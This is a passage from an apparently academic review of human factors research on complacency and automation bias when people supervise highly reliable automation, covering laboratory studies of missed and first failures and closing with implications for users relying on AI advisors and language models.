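Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people tend to trust or distrust a set of displays as a whole. If so, their participants behaved as if they had one system with an average reliability of about 83 percent. The experiment therefore shows that people may not adjust to differences between systems they use together, which is a problem for the rational view. It does not show that the level of reliability is unimportant.

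Another study suggests that an aid's reliability affects people more when they can learn each aid's record separately. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked students to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In one experiment, an 82 percent reliable aid and a 50 percent reliable aid appeared in separate sessions. A second experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random. Reliability affected performance more when the aids appeared separately. When they were mixed, it mattered more whether the advice on the current shape was right.

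### A system that fails twice in 40 minutes

Most of these machines fail far more often than anyone would accept in an aircraft or a power plant. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) came closer to realistic conditions. In that study, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

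About 25 participants (34 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points) caught the miss, while 67 percent caught the false alarm. A false alarm puts something on the screen for people to question, but when the automation misses a problem, they have to find it themselves.

Participants who missed the failures came to trust the automation more, and those who noticed them came to trust it less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of learned carelessness predicts. Those who noticed the failures also looked at the central feed for longer and returned to it more often. They may have been checking more carefully, but people also look longer at something odd once they have spotted it.

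The experiment had no group with a less reliable system, so it cannot show that near-perfect reliability caused the poor detection. The 34 percent is almost the same as the 33 percent that Parasuraman's group found in 1993 with automation of constant reliability that missed at least one malfunction in eight. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but detection may fall steeply at moderate levels of reliability and then level off.

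### Expectation, rarity and time

People could miss more of a reliable machine's failures for at least three reasons. They may expect it to work and so look less often. They may be bad at finding any rare signal, whether or not a machine is involved. Or they may be tired or bored because they have been watching longer by the time a failure occurs.

Most experiments that vary reliability also change how many failures people have to find, when the first one occurs, or both. In the standard flight simulation, raising the automation's reliability from 56.25 to 87.5 percent cuts the failures that people have to find in each 10-minute block from seven to two. If there is one malfunction a minute, a machine that is 90 percent reliable fails for the first time after 10 minutes on average, while one that is 99 percent reliable takes 100 minutes.

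People can miss targets because they are rare, even when no automation is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Anyone who supervises a reliable machine is also searching for a rare target, so some of what looks like complacency may be this effect.

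Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such tasks, distinguishes two ways in which a person can come to miss more. They may become worse at telling a signal from its background, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may demand stronger evidence before they report a signal, which is a stricter criterion. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate),

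where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who reports 90 percent of signals and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the other cases has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. If they become more cautious and raise false alarms on only 2 percent, the same sensitivity gives them a hit rate of about 69 percent. They now miss 31 percent of signals instead of 10, although they can see the signals just as well as before.

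Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, varied how often failures occurred while keeping the automation perfectly reliable. Ten pilots each made 32 simulated moon landings, half by hand and half fully automated. The failures were in the spacecraft: a thruster could stick on, or the radar could give noisy readings. Five pilots had failures in 8 of their landings, and the other five had them in 24. The pilots who had more failures were better at detecting and diagnosing them. Whether the pilot or the automation flew the landing made no significant difference.

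This suggests that the frequency of failures matters even when the automation never makes a mistake. But the groups were tiny, and a failure in a quarter of landings is not rare. The pilots with frequent failures also had three times as many chances to learn what a failure looked like. The groups differed in sensitivity, which practice should improve. If rarity had only made the other pilots more reluctant to report a failure, the groups should have differed in their criterion instead.

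In 2016, Barg-Walkow and Rogers isolated the effect of expectation by giving everyone in a simulated warehouse the same aid but telling them different things about its reliability. Zhang and colleagues report that participants heard that the aid was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, although it was 75 percent reliable for all of them. Those who heard 60 or 75 percent underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90 percent estimated it more accurately. But Schuler reports that what people heard did not change how often they went along with the aid.

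This is some evidence that expectation isn't the cause, but it applies only to expectations that come from a briefing. The aid was wrong in one case out of four, so people could soon judge it from their own experience. What people are told about a machine that almost never fails might influence them for longer, because nothing would happen to contradict it.

An experimenter could also vary the automation's actual reliability without making its failures rarer. In the standard simulation, the less reliable automation leaves seven of the 16 malfunctions in each block for people to catch. If the engines malfunctioned 56 times per block instead, the more reliable automation would also leave seven, so both groups would have the same number of failures to find in the same time. If the group with the more reliable automation still missed more, rarity and time on task could not explain the difference,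 though the busier display might.

Groups that work without automation can help measure the effect of rarity, but only if their signals are equally rare, and in the early experiments they were not. A fairer comparison would give these groups two malfunctions per block. If they missed as many as the people with automation, there would be little reason to attribute the misses to automation.

Time on task is easier to isolate. The experimenter can schedule the same failure early in the session for some people and late for others, while keeping the number of failures the same for everyone. Foroughi's side-by-side displays also keep time constant, because each person watches all three for equally long. However, those participants seem to have formed a single impression of the three displays, so the design was poor at separating expectation from rarity. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people got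 worse with experience is ambiguous, because a longer session makes people more tired and also gives them a longer record of the automation performing well to rely on.

### Whether aids below 70 percent are worse than none

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined studies that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. They estimated that the aid stopped helping when its reliability fell below about 70 percent. This threshold applies to overall performance and does not mark a point at which people start or stop noticing the aid's failures.

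In a task with two possible answers, advice from an aid that is right 60 percent of the time contains some information, because guessing would be right only half the time. People are also free to ignore the advice. If the aid does harm, that must be because people give its advice too much weight or because it takes up their attention.

A simple calculation shows how too much weight can do harm. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* when working alone and the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the person gives way in a fraction *w* of cases, regardless of who is right. The person's accuracy with the aid is then

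*a* + *w* × (*r* − *a*).

If a person who is 80 percent accurate alone defers to an automated aid in half of their disagreements, an aid that is 60 percent accurate lowers their accuracy to 70 percent, and one that is 90 percent accurate raises it to 85 percent. On these assumptions, the aid helps only if it is more accurate than the person, so an expert would need a more accurate aid than a novice would. People who defer mainly when they are unsure could benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are.

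Experiments at particular reliability levels are consistent with a threshold near 70 percent, above which an aid helps, but do not establish exactly where it lies. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with reliabilities of 85 and 96 percent helped people detect signals, while a 60 percent reliable aid did not. Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, found that an aid for recognising vehicle types still helped at 70 percent.

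*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) tested whether the reliability an aid needs to be useful has a fixed threshold. People looked for military vehicles with help from an imperfect aid. The threshold depended on whether the aid tended to miss vehicles or raise false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, and whether people had to find a vehicle or identify its type. It also varied greatly with how performance was measured. These conditions had less effect on people's trust and workload, so people may not notice when an aid is making their performance worse.

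Task difficulty also matters. Zhang's students responded no faster with the 82 percent reliable aid than without it, and more slowly with the 50 percent aid. But the benefits of an aid were clearer on the difficult shapes. This fits the calculation above, because people working alone are less accurate on those shapes.

In Schuler's combined data, people became more likely to accept an alarm unchecked than to check it once about 70 percent of alarms were correct. For silences, the figure was about 60 percent. Wickens and Dixon's threshold is also about 70 percent, and Schuler takes its similarity to the alarm figure as a sign that people check when they should. But under the checking rule, the right point to stop checking differs from task to task, so an average across many tasks cannot show that people chose well. With so few studies of checking, the match could also be a coincidence.

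### How many errors get through

An organisation choosing between two systems will usually care less about the share of failures that people miss than about how many errors get past both the machine and the person. Let *r* be the machine's reliability over all cases and *m* the miss rate, the share of its failures that the person does not catch. The proportion of cases that end in an uncaught error is

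(1 − *r*) × *m*.

Suppose a system is 90 percent reliable and its supervisor misses 30 percent of its failures. Uncaught errors then occur in 0.10 × 0.30, or 3.0 percent, of cases. If a new system is 99 percent reliable and the miss rate rises to 66 percent, as it was for the silent failure in the near-perfect experiment, uncaught errors occur in 0.01 × 0.66, or 0.66 percent, of cases. The supervisor is more than twice as likely to miss any given failure, but uncaught errors fall by 78 percent.

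More generally, if the old system has an error rate of *e*₁ and a miss rate of *m*₁, and the new one has *e*₂ and *m*₂, the new system leaves fewer uncaught errors when

*e*₂ × *m*₂ < *e*₁ × *m*₁.

The miss rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the new system will leave fewer uncaught errors if *e*₂ is smaller than *e*₁ × *m*₁, even if the supervisor stops looking altogether. In the example, *e*₁ × *m*₁ is 3 percent, so any system that is more than 97 percent reliable is an improvement. Below 97 percent, the result depends on how much people's monitoring deteriorates. The table compares possible replacements with the same old system.

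| Reliability of the new system | Miss rate at which it is no better than the old one | Uncaught errors if the person catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 37.5% | 8% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 97% | 100% | 3% |
| 99% | None | 1% |

Small improvements in reliability are therefore riskier than large ones. If reliability rises from 90 to 92 percent but the miss rate rises from 30 to 37.5 percent, 3 percent of cases still end in an uncaught error. A new system is also less likely to reduce uncaught errors if the supervisor already catches most of the old system's failures. If the supervisor missed only 5 percent of failures at 90 percent reliability, 0.5 percent of cases would end in an uncaught error. Switching to the 99 percent reliable system, with a 66 percent miss rate, would raise that to 0.66 percent.

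Gegoff's participants with the more detailed display accepted 24 percent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 35 percent from the more reliable one. The less reliable aid's information was inaccurate on 35 percent of missions, and the more reliable aid's on 10 percent. If the same proportion of those inaccuracies led to a wrong recommendation in both groups, the ratio of uncaught errors is 0.35 × 0.24 to 0.10 × 0.35, or 8.4 to 3.5. The more reliable aid would then leave less than half as many uncaught errors, even though people were worse at rejecting its mistakes.

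The same formula can compare automation with manual work, in which the person has to catch every malfunction. In the early flight simulations, people working by hand missed about 25 percent of engine malfunctions, and people with constant automation missed about 67 percent of the malfunctions it failed to catch. If automation caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions, 0.125 × 0.67, or about 8 percent, would go uncaught. If it caught 56.25 percent, about 29 percent would go uncaught, which is worse than manual work. Automation would have to catch about 63 percent to match manual work. This calculation ignores any benefit to the tracking and fuel tasks, and it assumes that people miss the same share at every level of reliability.

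The calculation counts all errors equally, which will often be wrong. A better machine may eliminate the easy errors and leave the ones that are hardest to detect and do the most damage. In the first example, uncaught errors fall to between a fifth and a quarter of their former number. If each remaining error does five times as much damage on average, total damage rises by 10 percent. People may also use a better machine for more work, or for more dangerous work. If they use it for five times as many cases, the number of uncaught errors also rises by 10 percent, even though the rate per case has fallen.

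Averages also don't show whether failures cluster. A machine's errors might be scattered over several months, or they might all occur on one day because a sensor has broken. Scattered errors give the supervisor many separate chances to notice a problem. Errors with a single cause may all look normal for the same reason, so a person who misses the first is likely to miss the rest. But clustering can also help, since someone who catches one error may find the others by looking for the same fault.

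Clustered failures are especially dangerous when they also disable the means of checking, as when the highlighting and the resolver failed together in Bowden and colleagues' experiment. The Royal Majesty's GPS worked on about 99.9 percent of days, but when it failed, the officers' hourly plots and the position alarm became useless too.

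## Whether the first failure is handled worse than later ones

A miss rate averages over every failure a person meets, so it can hide a difference between the first failure and later ones. In 2000 Merlo, Wickens and Yeh, who were studying displays that point out targets to people searching for them, argued that the first failure does the most harm because someone whose aid has always been right has no reason to expect a mistake. They argued that people cope better with later failures because they know the aid can be wrong.

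Researchers often build experiments around the first-failure effect by letting the automation work perfectly for an hour or more and then making it fail once. Far fewer have tested whether people handle the second failure better. Their results are mixed, and the clearest support comes from students in Berlin who ran a simulated life-support plant.

### What each view predicts

According to the attention view, people are attending to something else when the first failure happens, and they turn their attention back to the machine if they notice the failure. A person who misses it and never finds out should be just as likely to miss the second, or a little more likely. The improvement in people who do notice should also be temporary, because they can safely neglect the machine again once it is working properly.

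The rational view makes a similar prediction. The ideal checker in the earlier example misses the first error after a long clean run, then resumes checking for a while, unless the run was so long that one error barely changes the estimate. More people should therefore miss a first failure that comes late. The attention view also predicts this, since neglect has had longer to become a habit.

A sceptic can explain the effect without either view. People have had less practice when they meet the first failure in a session than when they meet the second, and the two failures may differ in difficulty. A student who sees the machine fail in the middle of a two-hour experiment can also guess what the experiment is about and look out for the next failure. But someone who has used the same machine at work for three years has little reason to expect another failure that afternoon.

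### Studies with one failure per person

In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman made an automated system fail only once per person. About half of the people who were also doing other tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late in the session than early. In a 1999 driving simulator study by De Waard and colleagues, cars drove themselves along an automated motorway, but the automation did not slow down when another vehicle cut in. About half of the drivers did not take over.

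These results are alarming, but neither experiment can show that the first failure is special, because no participant experienced a second one. People could realistically have missed half of all later failures too. In the 1993 flight simulation, automation with high constant reliability failed about two dozen times over four half-hour sessions, and people using constant-reliability automation missed roughly two thirds of its failures overall. If they had missed only the first failure, they would have missed about 1 in 24.

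A fair test compares everybody's first failure with everybody's second. Giving a second failure only to the people who missed the first can make chance look like learning. Suppose everyone has a 50 percent chance of noticing any failure, however many they have already met. Out of 40 people, about 20 will miss the first failure, and about 10 of those 20 will catch the second. This apparent improvement would disappear if the other 20 were also tested, because about 10 of them would miss the second failure. An even better test presents the same failure at the same moment to people who have met one before and people who have not.

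### An air traffic aid that failed twice

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. Half of the students had an aid that warned them when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. The experimenters told these students that the aid would miss a few such pairs and that finding them was an important part of the job. The aid missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. The other 20 students had no aid.

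| Average time to detect the conflict | Early conflict | Late conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose aid missed it | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Students with no aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant only for the early conflict. This looks like a first-failure effect, but the gap closed mainly because the students without an aid had slowed down, while those with the aid were barely faster at its second failure than at its first. A supporter of the effect could argue that two hours of watching slowed everyone by about 10 seconds, and that having seen the aid fail made its users about 12 seconds faster. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had no students whose aid failed for the first time at the end.

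The early difference may not be due to complacency either. The aid had given only a handful of correct warnings in the session before it first failed, so its users had little time to grow careless. They also had less practice at finding conflicts by themselves than the students with no aid, who had been doing it from the start.

The misses show the opposite pattern. Nobody in either group missed the early conflict, while 5 of the 20 students with the aid and 4 of the 20 without it missed the late one. The average times almost certainly leave out the students who missed it. Counting each miss as 90 seconds, the time a conflict stayed on the screen, would raise the late averages to about 42 seconds with the aid and 37 without it. By that measure, people handled the aid's second failure worse than its first, probably because they were tired. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that complacency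 might not be a serious problem in fairly short sessions.

Two later studies also compared first and later failures, with conflicting results. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave people a decision aid in a simulated command-and-control task and found that they did better after the first failure. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), who studied displays that predict the paths of nearby aircraft, found no such improvement. When the same people meet failures one after another, practice can produce an improvement unrelated to the aid, and fatigue can hide a real one.

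### The simulated life-support plant

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin ran the experiments that come closest to a fair test. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a valve leaked or jammed or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. Some versions also listed the steps for dealing with it or carried them out. The student had to order the right repair, which took 60 seconds, and the fault remained if the diagnosis was wrong. Students also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon as soon as it appeared, so they had to divide their attention, as in the flight simulation.

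Before using the aid, the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. The experimenters then told them that the aid could fail and warned them to check its output.

The simulation hides each reading until the student clicks on it, then shows it for 10 seconds. In later versions of the experiment, the researchers worked out in advance which steps a person needs to confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults need two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest need two readings and two adjustments to the system, to see how it reacts. A student's score is the share of these steps they complete between the alarm and the repair order. This is the kind of standard Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It also lets researchers distinguish a student who skipped a check from one who made every check and still got the answer wrong.

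*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments with this plant. In one, 42 students used an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Between 36 and 50 percent followed the wrong diagnosis, depending on how much of the work the aid did, though the differences between the versions were not significant. Of another 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too hard for people with this training, and the wrong advice misled those who followed it.

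Until then, the students had checked the aid fairly sensibly. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they kept completing about 93.5 percent of the necessary steps, from 97.6 percent for the simplest faults to 91.1 percent for the hardest. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip steps on the hardest faults, and they usually skipped the adjustments, which took longer than opening a reading. The rational view predicts that people will save time in this way.

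It explains less well what happened when the aid was wrong. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so they had not saved the time or clicks that checking takes. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues suggested that this was another case of looking but not seeing.

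### Silent failures and wrong diagnoses

Each student in that experiment met only one wrong diagnosis, so its results cannot be used to compare first and later failures. An earlier experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), allows that comparison. In it, 23 students worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth. It handled the next two correctly, raised no alarm for the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

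Some students trained with an aid that never failed and had only the experimenters' warning that it might. For the others, the aid failed to report two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each part of the training so that they knew about these misses.

| Failure during the test | Students with only a warning | Students who had met silent failures in training |
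|---|---|---|
| First silent failure: share who missed it | 80% | 18% |
| Second silent failure: share who missed it | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: share who followed it | About 74% | About 74% |

The first row is the best evidence for a first-failure effect in any of these studies. Both groups faced the same fault at the same point in the session, so neither its difficulty nor fatigue can explain why one group missed it more than four times as often. The students who had only been warned then did almost as well as the others on the second silent failure. For them, experiencing one silent failure in the test apparently helped about as much as experiencing two in training with feedback.

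These percentages are based on few students. The 80 percent appears to be 8 out of 10, and the 22 percent 2 out of 9, although the group had 12 members. Even if every uncounted student had caught the first silent failure and missed the second, the share who missed the failure would have fallen from 67 percent to 42 percent, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. The second silent failure also came only about 20 minutes after the first, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

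It is unclear whether better checking caused the improvement. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had met silent failures in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others, which fits the idea that experience made them more watchful. But the students who caught the first silent failure had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. With so few students, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed, but it is also possible that experience mainly helped them recognise silent failures.

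Experiencing silent failures did not protect the students against the wrong diagnosis. Every student had been through at least two silent failures before it came, and those with the special training had been through four, but about three quarters of each group still followed it. Skipped checks were the main cause here. Over the nine faults before any failure, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who later followed it.

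Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the reverse pattern. Students whose aid had given wrong diagnoses in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the plant more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn that the alarm can fail, or that the diagnosis can be wrong, without concluding that the whole aid is unreliable. This may be sensible if the two functions are independent. But if one broken sensor can cause both kinds of failure, a person who has seen one kind has good reason to expect the other.

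An instructor who wants to prepare operators would therefore have to stage each important kind of failure, some of which nobody will foresee. Warnings seem to do very little, since all of these students had one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is true of these experiments if "prevent" means eliminate, but exposure to failures did change how students behaved, at least when the next failure was of the same kind.

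### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

The students in Bahner's study received the wrong diagnosis last, after the silent failures, so their results cannot show which kind of failure does more harm when it comes first. In 2015 Wickens and colleagues tested this with another process-control simulation. People used an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

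The aid made people faster and more accurate while it worked. When its advice was missing, people took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpreted as the effect of complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, and they attributed this larger loss to automation bias.

This is consistent with 80 percent of Bahner's students missing a silent failure. In the 2015 study only the advice was missing, and people presumably still knew they had something to diagnose. Bahner's silent failures removed the alarm as well, so the students first had to notice that something was wrong. An aid that obviously stops helping is probably the least dangerous of the three, because its user knows to take over.

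The comparison covers only the first failure, so it cannot show whether people would have handled a second one better. It does show that different kinds of first failure can have different effects. An experimenter may find a small effect after staging an obvious loss of advice but a large one after staging confident wrong advice, even if people are equally unprepared for both.

### Meeting a second wrong diagnosis

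The other experiment in the 2012 paper tested whether people who have seen one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow the next. Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once the student approved its diagnosis. Half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. In both groups, the aid diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before a final wrong diagnosis. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could anticipate the end. The table gives the number of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

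| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Aid had not failed before | Aid had failed once before |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to be misled. Manzey and colleagues found the difference statistically significant (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05. If one more of the students who had not seen a failure had caught the error, the p-value would be about 0.09. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported on the same 88 students, so the two papers are not independent confirmation.

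Nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 5 correct diagnoses, 6 students with no earlier experience of a failure followed the wrong advice, while none of those with such experience did. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 and 2. The smaller difference after 20 could be chance, but both the attention view and the rational view predict it, since an early failure should matter less as the aid's good record grows. The longer interval is more relevant to highly reliable automation, and the experiment provides hardly any evidence that earlier experience of a failure helps at that interval.

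Manzey's experiment did not support the other prediction of the two views, that more people miss a first failure the later it comes. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after 5 correct ones, and three when it came after 20. Molloy and Parasuraman had found the opposite, but their participants were watching for a failure that the automation did not announce, and fatigue affects that task more. In Manzey's experiment, an alarm alerted students to every fault.

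The experiment also shows how people can check everything and still be wrong. As soon as a student had decided about the final diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong advice, 6 had skipped necessary readings. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of these could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the reading they had opened was far lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly say why. Of the 77 students who had caught the error, only 4 could not recall all the necessary readings.

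This supports the idea that the students had looked at the flow reading without taking it in. The questions came after the decision, though, so some students may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit their decision. Mosier's pilots, who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared, may have done the same. In both cases the aid's advice outweighed the evidence against it, but a designer would want to know when this happened, because a clearer display might help someone who never took in the reading and would do less for someone who took it in and then explained it away.

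The proportion of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis also varies widely. It was 20 percent in this experiment, 43 percent in the same paper's other experiment and 74 percent in Bahner's. Reichenbach and colleagues gave a range of 20 to 75 percent for their laboratory's earlier studies. The participants were all engineering students who worked with versions of the same plant and were warned that the aid might be wrong. Differences in the training and the aid presumably account for much of the range. A single figure for how badly people handle a first failure would therefore mean little.

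### Trust and checking after a failure

How long any improvement could last depends partly on how people behave after a failure. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes failed. Participants' trust fell when the fault occurred and recovered only slowly.

Manzey and colleagues saw much the same among the students who worked with the life-support plant for two hours. An early mistake by the aid sharply reduced trust, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. The researchers estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early mistake. When the aid failed again, trust fell less than it had the first time.

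Students who had seen the early mistake completed 97.4 percent of the necessary checks over the rest of the session, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the gap did not shrink as their trust recovered. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a failure changes behaviour for longer than it changes attitudes. This counts against the idea that people check less simply because their trust has returned, but both groups checked nearly everything, so there was little room for a change to show. The students who checked more still followed the final wrong diagnosis about as often as the others (2 students compared with 3).

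A driving study found the reverse: trust took time to recover, while checking returned to normal almost at once. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch videos. In one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust eight times and wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

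Trust fell by 31 percent on average when the first swerve came early and by 35 percent when it came late, but the difference was not significant. Among the 20 drivers with early swerves, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. These drivers looked at the road more when the car began to swerve but soon went back to their videos. By the end they were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

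The kind of failure may explain why the drivers went back to normal and the students did not. If a car's failures are obvious, such as a lurch into the next lane, a driver can feel safe watching a video because the next failure will be obvious too. A wrong diagnosis looks like a right one, so the only protection is to keep checking. The instructions also differed. The experimenters had told the students to check every diagnosis, while the drivers had permission to do something else.

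There are reasons to be cautious about the driving result. The drivers had already met slight swerves in an earlier drive, although the experimenters told them that each drive used a different version of the system. That earlier drive also had heavy rain and money at stake, and the drivers looked at the video 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in good weather. So they did adjust their attention to the danger they saw. But nobody could overlook the swerves, so the study measured how people react to a failure they know about. In the near-perfect automation experiment described earlier, people who overlooked the failures came to trust the machine more.

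### How firm the effect is

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence for a first-failure effect in 2010 and called it equivocal. That was fair at the time, and the 2012 experiment has strengthened the case only moderately. The support comes mostly from two comparisons in one laboratory, one with about 20 students and the other with a result of borderline statistical significance. Both are well designed because they compare how people with and without experience of a failure handle the same kind of failure, so the sceptic's alternative explanations, practice and difficulty, don't apply to them.

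Suspicion is harder to rule out. A student who has seen the aid fail once may well expect the experimenters to make it fail again. In one sense this is the effect Merlo, Wickens and Yeh described, since they thought people cope better once they know failures happen. But the expectation is probably much stronger in a laboratory than at work, where months may pass before the next failure. The longest interval in these experiments was about two hours, and the advantage had almost disappeared by then.

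The evidence supports the first-failure effect only in a narrower form than is usually claimed. People who know that an aid has failed in a particular way are better prepared, for a while, when it fails that way again. The effect depends on their knowing about the failure. In the 1993 flight simulation, an undetected malfunction went away after a few seconds, so many participants probably never learned how often the automation had failed. That would explain why they kept missing most of its failures long after the first. In the life-support plant, by contrast, an undetected fault drove the readings further and further out of range.

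Of the participants in these comparisons, only the pilots in the traffic-display study were doing a job they knew well, and that study found no first-failure effect. Professionals may have met many failures over the years, but the ones they remember will mostly be those that were easy to notice. The officers of the Royal Majesty had seen GPS losses before, but mostly ones that set off an alarm. If the benefit of experience is as specific to the type of failure as Bahner's results suggest, those losses would have done little to prepare them for a silent one.

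## What the findings predict for users of dependable AI advisors

An AI advisor answers questions or recommends actions, and a person makes the decision. Many people use one under the conditions in which laboratory participants missed failures. The advisor has been right for weeks, other work is waiting, checking an answer takes time, and errors are rare. But taking advice differs from watching gauges, and some of the differences make errors harder to catch.

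### How far an advisor resembles monitored automation

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the older findings to AI. One of their examples is Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried out Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US accident in 2016. He wrote that he became "so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits" because he was absorbed in emails and calls. His situation combined steady automation with competing tasks, as the 1993 experiment did. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects much the same of generative AI, saying it is accurate so often that people "lose their sense of suspicion over time". This evidence is only an anecdote and an opinion, and the anecdote is about supervising a car rather than taking advice from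 an AI.

Someone who asks an advisor a question usually reads the answer, so their attention can't drift from the output as participants' attention drifted from the engine gauges. It can still drift from the evidence behind the answer. The closest laboratory parallel is therefore Manzey's life-support plant, where an alarm drew every student to the diagnosis and each then chose which readings to open. Users can still make omission errors, because an answer can leave something out. A user who asks about a medicine and reads nothing about interactions may assume there are none, much as Bowden's participants overlooked aircraft that the automation had not highlighted.

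A more serious difference is that the user often has no gauge or hidden reading to show whether the answer is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on matters with no clear right answer, such as life choices. The models' answers can also be partly correct, and they present fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts, whereas a stray engine gauge looked different from a normal one.

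Even when users can check an AI advisor's answer, doing so may take as much work as the advisor saved. To check a summary of a long document thoroughly, the user has to read the document. Legal citations are easier to check because a lawyer can look each one up, but Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers apparently skipped an easy check, which is much closer to complacency as the laboratory researchers understood it.

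If no useful check is possible, the user is not complacent by the definition in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, because no sensible standard requires a check that cannot reveal anything. The user may still have been wrong to rely on the advisor for that question. We can learn little about that mistake from the monitoring experiments, because their participants did not choose which tasks to automate.

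Users may also never learn that an answer was wrong. Someone who repeats a false date in a report, for example, may never be corrected. The evidence for a first-failure effect comes from people who knew the aid had failed before, so a user who has missed nine errors may be as badly prepared for the tenth as for the first.

### Predictions that could separate the views

Both the attention view and the rational view predict that users will check less as a clean record grows and more after they notice an error. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, puts the change in belief into a formula. Suppose somebody tells the user that the advisor has reliability *ρ*₀, and the user gives this statement as much weight as *κ* observed answers. After *n* answers, of which the user has seen *m* to be right, their estimate of its reliability is

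(*κ* × *ρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*).

If a company tells its staff that the advisor is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a user gives that warning as much weight as seeing 20 answers, then 100 correct answers raise the user's estimate of the advisor's accuracy from 95 to 99.2 percent. If the user gives the warning as much weight as 200 answers, the estimate rises only to 96.7 percent. In Trattner's model, users are less likely to check an answer as this estimate rises, and also as checking takes more effort. If users never see an error, the warning should therefore lose its effect, and sooner for those who gave it little weight at first.

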